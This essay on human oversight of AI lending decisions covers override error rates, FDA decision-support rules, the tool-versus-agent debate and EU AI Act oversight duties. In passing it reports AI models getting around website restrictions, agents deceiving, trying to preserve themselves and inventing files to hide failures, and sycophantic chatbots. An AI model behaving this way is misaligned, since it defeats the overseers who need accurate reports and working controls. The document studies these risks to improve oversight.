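An officer who corrects 30 per cent of the model's mistakes but overturns 4 per cent of its correct answers leaves the bank with 13 more errors than the model would have made alone. The model makes 11.5 times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so to reduce errors, an officer must correct wrong ones at more than 11.5 times the rate at which they overturn correct ones. With only two possible answers, more than half of the officer's overrides must therefore be right. In the example, 39 per cent of this officer's overrides are right, compared with 59 per cent for the officer who helps.

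The bank may not notice the 13 extra errors. If officers working without the model would have made 120 errors, 93 is an improvement, and managers will probably call the system a success. To discover the extra errors, they would have to compare the system's results with those of the model alone.

A correction rate of 30 per cent is a reasonable figure. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, experienced tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time when the AI's label was wrong, so they got only about a third right. People without tutoring experience were wrong 75.5 per cent of the time. Both groups did better on these questions without AI suggestions.

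Oversight also gets harder as models improve. For an officer who corrects half of the model's mistakes, the bank can tolerate this many detrimental overrides before the review does more harm than good:

| Model's errors per 1,000 | Highest tolerable rate of detrimental overrides |
|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5% |
| 80 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 1.0% |

A bank can make human review more likely to reduce errors by choosing which files officers review. Suppose the model is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 applications, and 50 of its 80 errors are among them. The officer who corrects 30 per cent of the model's errors and spoils 4 per cent of its correct decisions now reviews only those 200. That corrects 15 errors and creates 6, so the total falls from 80 to 71, whereas it rose when the same officer reviewed all 1,000.

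Measuring these rates takes care because the bank finds out when someone it approved defaults, but never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. The bank could ask experienced staff to examine a sample of files thoroughly, then compare their verdicts with the model's and the officer's. It should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, since they harm different people.

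### When the model is better than the officer

These figures support the strongest objection to leaving the conclusion to a person, which is that, as with the argument from human flourishing, applicants are harmed when the officer is less accurate than the model. In the example above, the less accurate officer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one for 37 people, and the bank would struggle to justify this to them as a way of protecting human agency.

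One reply is that people need to be able to contest decisions about them. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) complains that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person affected can still "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. Dana could tell an officer about the nine years of earlier work, and an officer who had weighed the evidence could say how much difference it made.

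But the bank could offer this without having officers decide every case. It could follow the model's recommendation by default and let anyone who is refused appeal to an officer. That might even improve accuracy if people with a good case are more likely to appeal. However, not everyone uses appeals. Ji points out that disadvantaged people often know less about how institutions work and have fewer people they trust for guidance, so the bank would also need officers to review some refusals that nobody has challenged.

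Another reply is that the model's accuracy comes from past cases, and the next one may be different. If the largest employer in Dana's town announced yesterday that it was closing, the officer may know this before it shows up in any data. Koon also worries that, over time, beating people on some narrow measure becomes a reason to rely on a system more, and that people may stop considering whatever the measure leaves out.

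This is a good reason to keep people involved, but a weaker reason for evidence-first design. The list of evidence comes from the same model, so it can be wrong in the same unusual cases, as participants found when they all misjudged the price of one house. The officer needs the original documents and some knowledge from outside the file. The officer also has to recognise which cases are unusual, because someone who treats every applicant as an exception will make many harmful overrides.

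The last reply is that officers who never reach their own conclusions will lose the ability to do so. Benk and Miller offer slight support for this. People in every group got better at telling real themes from false ones, and those with the evidence-first design improved most. But each person solved only 20 puzzles, which is a short test of anyone's skills. It also seems unfair to make today's applicants bear the burden of training officers. The bank could have officers practise on old files whose outcomes it already knows.

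So the objection largely succeeds for routine applications where the bank has measured the model and found it better than its officers. The replies are much stronger for uncertain, unusual or disputed applications, where an officer is also most likely to improve the result.

### The FDA's test for medical software

American medical law already has a rule about leaving the conclusion to a person. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. A law passed in 2016 exempts some decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on which products qualify. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four conditions:

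1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or other medical knowledge, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

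To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in tests. It also wants the screen to show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent, critical decisions can't meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check. The FDA cites automation bias here, which it says can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something the software didn't flag.

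In its 2026 revision, the FDA is more lenient toward software that gives a single answer. A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction normally fails the third condition, since the FDA expects the software to offer options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The policy could also cover a program that predicts the long-term risk of a heart attack, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

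Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental move towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the changes as more than minor and calls it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

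The FDA's test doesn't require evidence-first design. A program that recommends one antibiotic and explains why is close to what Miller calls Bluster. Under the exception for single answers, the developer will usually be the first to judge that no other option is appropriate. A doctor can't check that judgement without seeing the alternatives and the evidence against them, and Miller's design would provide both.

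The larger weakness is that the test concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, not what they do with it. The experiments on explanations suggest that many people who can review the basis for a recommendation won't. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests. These tests could include wrong recommendations to measure how often doctors notice them.

The FDA has no authority over loans, but a bank could apply its reasoning about time. The officer who has to sign off on 90 files a day can't independently review each recommendation, however clear the on-screen explanation is. The bank would have to send the officer fewer files or stop describing the result as the officer's decision.

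*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and that patients, doctors and companies had sent it hundreds of comments by November. The agency's discussion paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the general approach, noting that these devices range from programs that inform patients to systems that can start clinical orders. A doctor's chance to review a system's reasons is worth much less if the system has already sent the order.

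## Whether useful tools turn into agents, and what oversight then requires

A bank that wants its lending software only to advise may face a rival whose software gives applicants an answer within a minute. AI safety researchers have argued since 2012 about whether advisory systems can last under such competitive pressure. They mostly had in mind machines far more intelligent than people, but the bank faces the same choice between software that works out what to do and software that also does it.

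### Advice without action

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that engineers build "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky was then helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was reviewing an institute that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. A tool then shows a person the result and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ask for another.

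His case rests on three premises:

- Programmers can separate calculating from acting, and in most software they already do.
- A program that only displays its calculations has no goal that would be served by misleading the user.
- Advice from a very intelligent system would be extremely useful even if the system never acted on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He thought the word "display" hid most of the difficulty. A driver can check a route on a map, but a chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not be able to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The system therefore has to choose what to tell the user, and its designers have to give it a standard for choosing.

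Yudkowsky argues that the obvious standards for choosing what to tell a user can go wrong. A system that tries to make the user's beliefs accurate may choose a truth that does harm. In an example he takes from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that death is certain. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the system instead aims for a good outcome, it may say something false to bring that outcome about.

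Karnofsky's premise about separating calculation from action has held up well, since engineers can still connect the same model to either a screen or a payment service. His premise about misleading the user has held up less well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which chatbots endorsed users' views and conduct more often than human judges did, and users trusted the more flattering chatbots more. Training that rewards answers people like is enough to cause this, even if the chatbot has no access to anyone's bank account. A loan assistant trained on officers' approval could similarly learn to give whichever reasons officers accept most readily.

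Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval. People notice the programs that need their input, but programmers usually leave the person out when human input isn't worth the trouble.

Karnofsky later came to think tool AI was more likely to be infeasible than he had thought in 2012, though he still saw some potential in it. He explains in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that progress in reinforcement learning persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also found it harder to believe that engineers could make a system's reasoning transparent.

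### Why agents might outcompete tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, makes the best-known argument that tool AI won't last even if it works. Half of the argument is economic. If a person's check takes up half the time each decision takes, making the software infinitely fast can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, the person holds it back more, and its owner gains more by removing the person.

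The person may also start to make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The loan officer who adds 13 errors to the model's 80 likewise makes the results worse.

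The other half of the argument is that a system that can choose its own actions can also choose which examples to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 100 where answers change from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it may need about 100 to locate the point to within one unit. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only seven. Similarly, lending software that could approve a few applicants above the usual risk limit would learn whether such people repay, while an advisory model would have to wait for an officer to approve some.

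But that doesn't require the software to control lending. Managers could approve the experiment, set its budget and decide which applicants are eligible. A system can also act freely during training and only give advice afterwards. AlphaGo, which Gwern uses as an example, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, and its owners could still have used the finished program only to suggest moves.

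Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when its actions don't help. The Claude models that worked around restrictions on real websites show that a capable agent may not have learned this.

Events have supported the economic argument more than Karnofsky's expectation that tools would remain the norm. Companies now sell agents on the promise that users can hand over whole tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, a free agent that can send emails, change files and run commands, has gathered more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub since late 2025. The stars indicate a lot of interest in such software, though they don't measure regular use.

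Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, so society should try to stop them. In practice, most of the pressure to build agents has come from everyday wants, such as having email answered.

The pressure also varies between industries. A trading program that waits for a person loses its advantage within a fraction of a second, whereas someone borrowing £8,000 for a van can usually wait a few hours. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together can slow the move to agents. All of these apply to banks, which are probably tempted by agents mainly because they could save on officers' time.

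### Bounded services and a predictor without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects very capable AI to be a large collection of services, each with a limited job, limited resources and a deadline, and rejects the assumption that it must be one machine with broad goals. A translation system, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. He argues that a system with a bounded job has no reason to seek power or preserve itself, and that a wide enough range of services could do everything people want from a general agent.

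Drexler also responds to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation. Designers can have a system estimate what would happen if the user chose each option, without rewarding it for steering the user towards any of them. A loan assistant could estimate the bank's losses under approval, refusal and a smaller loan, and receive no reward for the officer's agreement. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are misleadingly attractive.

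Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones when considering the pressure to remove people. Missile defence and financial trading need fast reactions, so people will let machines control them. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so he expects senior people to keep making the strategic decisions. At the bank, software might decide small loans while managers decide how much risk to take and whom to try to serve.

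This seems right about managers' incentives, but it offers little protection to loan officers, who make the tactical decisions. Many small decisions can also add up to a policy that nobody chose. If the software refuses most self-employed applicants, the bank has in effect stopped lending to them, regardless of its stated strategy. Drexler suggests that a hurried decision-maker could scan a list of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice", but a person who does that every time has little control over the decisions.

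In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that AI has developed much as he expected. Developers now combine several models and programs into structured workflows, and most "agentic" products carry out particular tasks. He compares a good system to a large organisation. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among the plans, and specialised systems do the work within a fixed budget.

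Drexler is right about the combined systems. But OpenClaw is far from a narrow service, because its users give one general-purpose assistant access to their files, messages and command line. The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic reported are also a problem for his view, because the Claude models did their damage while working on bounded exercises. Drexler could reply that the accidental internet connection was a failure to enforce the boundary. If so, most of the safety comes from enforcing the boundary rather than from keeping the task small.

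The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues make a more radical proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025): "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. They argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves, and cite experiments in which agents have done so. One component of Scientist AI would develop theories about the world and another would use them to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so that the system wouldn't give a confident answer when several theories fitted the evidence.

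Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help human researchers and as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. In lending, an agent might propose 3,000 refusals a month. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each refusal was mistaken, and the bank could hold back those whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold for officers to review. If 5 per cent of refusals were held back, officers would have 150 cases to read each month, or about seven per working day.

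The premise that agents sometimes conceal things now looks stronger. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. It is less certain that a system without goals can keep up with agents. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, so it can't show how a finished Scientist AI would compare with an agent on accuracy or cost. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors.

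The guardrail also wouldn't keep AI in a purely advisory role. Once the bank connects the predictor to a rule that blocks or releases letters, the two together determine what happens to applicants. The people who set the threshold would need to check it regularly, as they would with any other automatic decision.

### How a score becomes an automatic refusal

The bank could also slide from tool to agent without a rival or a new invention. Suppose it begins with the score design, in which Dana's application appears beside a default risk of 8 per cent. Each later change has a sensible reason:

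| Change | Why managers make it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The score becomes a recommendation | Officers treat the same 8 per cent differently, so managers set a limit of 7 per cent and the screen shows "refuse" | Show the limit without a verdict, and let officers depart from it if they give a written reason |
| The recommendation becomes a default | Officers accept 99 per cent of recommendations, so each one takes effect at 5 p.m. unless somebody objects | Test whether officers are really checking, and send unread cases to another officer instead of refusing them |
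| The default becomes an automatic action | Almost nobody objects, so the wait until 5 p.m. only delays applicants | Require approval from outside the lending department, with a maximum loan size and an expiry date |

The 99 per cent agreement may only show that officers have stopped reading, even though it looks like good evidence for the model. The careful officer in the earlier example, who corrected half of the model's mistakes, overrode about 68 of its 1,000 recommendations and so agreed with 93 per cent of them. If the same officer gets tired and overrides only 10, agreement rises to 99 per cent even though the model hasn't improved.

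Managers can tell these explanations apart by planting errors, for example by adding 40 copied files with known mistakes over a year. If officers catch half of the mistakes planted in January but only a tenth of those planted in December, the rising agreement is a warning. If they still catch half in December, the model has probably improved.

Karnofsky's original proposal allowed for something like this gradual shift. A tool might at first ask people to approve each request for more data, and its makers could drop some of these reviews once it was clear that the steps worked as intended. Dropping reviews is reasonable if they really tested the steps. At the bank, each reduction in human checking makes the next one look safer, because the people who might have found problems are no longer looking.

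The bank could also work out what human review is worth. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each of 1,000 files works about 333 hours, which costs £10,000 at £30 an hour. The careful officer reduces the number of errors from 80 to 68, so the bank pays roughly £830 for each error it avoids. That may be worth paying for loans of £8,000 but not for overdrafts of £300. A bank that does this calculation, and counts the harm to applicants as well as its own losses, might still automate the overdrafts, but it would have a reason not to automate the loans as well.

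### Why overseers get worse at overseeing

Once software acts, the usual safeguard is a person who supervises it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising current AI agents wears down the abilities this person needs.

One problem is that the user who is supposed to intervene also benefits from letting the agent continue. A loan officer, particularly one with a target of 90 files a day, wants the agent to finish the file but is also supposed to stop it if something is wrong. Every interruption makes the officer less productive.

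Another problem is approval fatigue. Many agents ask for permission repeatedly, and people who keep seeing the same request stop paying attention to it. If the lending agent asks for approval ten times per file, an officer with 90 files gets 900 requests in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every 30 seconds. If it asks only before refusing someone, and refuses 30 per cent of applicants, the officer gets 27 requests and has almost 17 minutes for each. But then nobody checks the loans the agent approves, so some people may get loans they can't afford.

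The officer also has more to understand than with an ordinary model. An agent produces plans, messages, records of the programs it used and a written account of its reasoning, often faster than anyone can read them. That account may not match what led the agent to act. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

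The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, in an article about industrial plants and aircraft called "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to take over in the most difficult situations after long periods with little practice. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience with failures.

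An officer who assessed applications for ten years before the bank adopted the agent will probably recognise a forged payslip, but someone who joined last year and has only ever approved the agent's work may not. The bank might not notice the difference until most of the experienced officers have retired.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how bad oversight could change the agent itself. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired officers quickly approve smooth summaries and query complicated ones, training could favour smooth summaries, which would be even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't claim that anyone has measured all of it.

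Some of the other evidence is also indirect, including developers' own reports of boredom and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that a loan officer gets worse at spotting errors after a year of supervising an agent. The slogan therefore goes beyond the evidence, though Bainbridge's argument and the long record of automation bias make it plausible.

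One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to judge a search engine's results, whereas with an agent they are expected to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. Some people may adapt anyway, but a bank shouldn't assume its officers have when it could test them.

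### Remedies and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents. For the lending agent, these could include:

- Officers write down their own view of selected files before they see the agent's decision.
- The agent completes a group of related steps and presents them together, so that officers don't have to approve each one.
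- Other software checks things that need no judgement, such as whether the payslips add up.
- Officers regularly assess some applications without AI.
- Managers plant known errors, and give officers a break or more training if they miss too many.
- Auditors compare the agent's summary of what it did with the original activity log.
- Officers who review refusals have no target for the number of files they clear.

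Earlier experiments support some of these measures, such as asking people to commit to a view first, but Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them all together. They think organisations should combine several because none is enough by itself. Breaks, audits and planted errors don't depend on officers noticing that they are tired.

Recording how long officers spend on each file is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could later use the records to decide whom to dismiss. Officers who know that the bank measures reading time may also leave files open while they do something else. Planted errors are harder to game, although officers who suspect a test may be unusually careful that day.

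Changing the target is probably the most useful remedy and the hardest to persuade a bank to adopt. An officer who gets a bonus for speed will treat any on-screen warning as an obstacle. But if the bank lets officers work slowly, it loses some of the savings that made the agent attractive, so it has to decide whether the remaining savings are worth having.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people with relevant expertise supervised an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they looked for the system's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops recorded people's experiences, so they don't show which method finds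 the most errors, but the bank could compare the methods by planting errors.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so the same duty covers an advisory score and an agent. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

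- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the bank to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

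Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Article 14 is more demanding than a rule requiring only that a person approve each decision. It covers automation bias explicitly, and its provision for a stop button matters a great deal for software that acts by itself. But a system can satisfy much of the article on paper while the officer does very little. For example, officers may be told about automation bias but not given time to read the payslips.

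Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made a broader criticism in 2022 after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight. He found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected of them. He argued that such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can more easily justify using a faulty algorithm if it can point to a human overseer. The overseer may then take the blame when the algorithm fails.

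Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification. A bank could also test its oversight first, by planting errors for officers to catch before it launches the agent and cancelling the launch if they miss most of them.

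Faas and colleagues summarise four conditions for effective oversight, proposed by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, that could make such a test more specific. The officer with 90 files a day meets only one of them clearly:

| Condition | The officer's position | What the bank could change |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Can override any decision | Nothing, provided overrides take effect |
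| Enough knowledge to recognise a problem | Has five minutes for a check that takes 20 | Send fewer files and show the original documents |
| Control over one's own attention and conduct | Is tired by mid-afternoon | Add breaks and share difficult cases among officers |
| Motivation to do the job properly | Has a target that rewards quick approval | Remove the target for reviewers |

A stop button provides only the power to change the result. The other three conditions depend mostly on staffing and management, which the software's developer can't supply.

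### Limited agents and obeyed tools

Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in February 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They describe a scale that starts with programs whose output has no effect on what happens next and ends with agents that can write and run new code without human limits. Their central claim is that the more control people give up, the greater the risk to them. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People avoided a disaster by checking one warning system against another.

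This is a good argument against the far end of the scale, but it leaves room for agents with less freedom, which Mitchell and colleagues accept. It also assumes that people keep more control when the software does less, which isn't always true. Gwern points out that navigation apps only look like tools, because so many drivers follow their directions that the apps change the traffic. If officers accept 99 per cent of the bank's scores, the model determines who gets credit, even though it doesn't send the letters.

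An agent with firm limits may sometimes be easier to govern than a tool whose recommendations everyone follows. Suppose a bank lets an agent approve loans of up to £1,000, and no more than 200 a day. Whatever goes wrong, the agent can't lend more than £200,000 before the next morning's review. The database rejects any larger loan, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. The agent holds each refusal for a day before sending it, and a log it can't edit records every step.

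Auditors then read 50 randomly chosen refusals each week. If a bad rule causes 4 per cent of all refusals, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. The auditors still have to recognise the mistake, but reading 50 files a week instead of 90 a day gives them time to do so. When officers obey the score, they still sign each refusal, so the bank may never think to audit the refusals as automatic decisions.

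People who use agents seem to want limits of this kind. Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw and rate each on a scale from 1 to 5. The students were comfortable letting it search files or plan a schedule. They trusted it least (3.10) when it wrote and sent an email to a professor, and this was also when they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). Checking which assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. Some students regretted letting the agent act even when they thought it had done the job well, because it had gone further than they would have allowed.

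The researchers conclude that people worry most about actions that others can see and nobody can undo. The study is small, and only one task involved sending something to another person, so it can't separate the two concerns. It still supports a practical rule for the bank, which is to let the agent collect documents freely but require it to ask before telling an applicant anything final.

The phrase "human control" is too vague on its own to guide a design. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared two Reddit communities in their first days. In the one for people running OpenClaw, discussions of control were about permissions, limits and ways to undo an action. In the one about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people were more concerned with trust and whether agents' posts were legitimate. A bank needs both kinds of control, because even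 a perfect log won't satisfy an applicant who thinks no software should have refused the loan.

Firm limits can also loosen over time. The managers who turned a score into an automatic refusal could just as easily raise the £1,000 limit to £5,000 and cut the weekly sample to ten files. The chance that the sample includes a case caused by the bad rule would then fall to about 34 per cent. Someone outside the lending department would therefore have to approve each change, and the agent's permissions should lapse unless that person renews them.

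Some decisions are also much harder to reverse than others. The bank can reconsider a refused overdraft the following week with little harm, but a family wrongly refused a mortgage may have lost the house by then. Mortgage applications should therefore wait for an officer who has time to read them.
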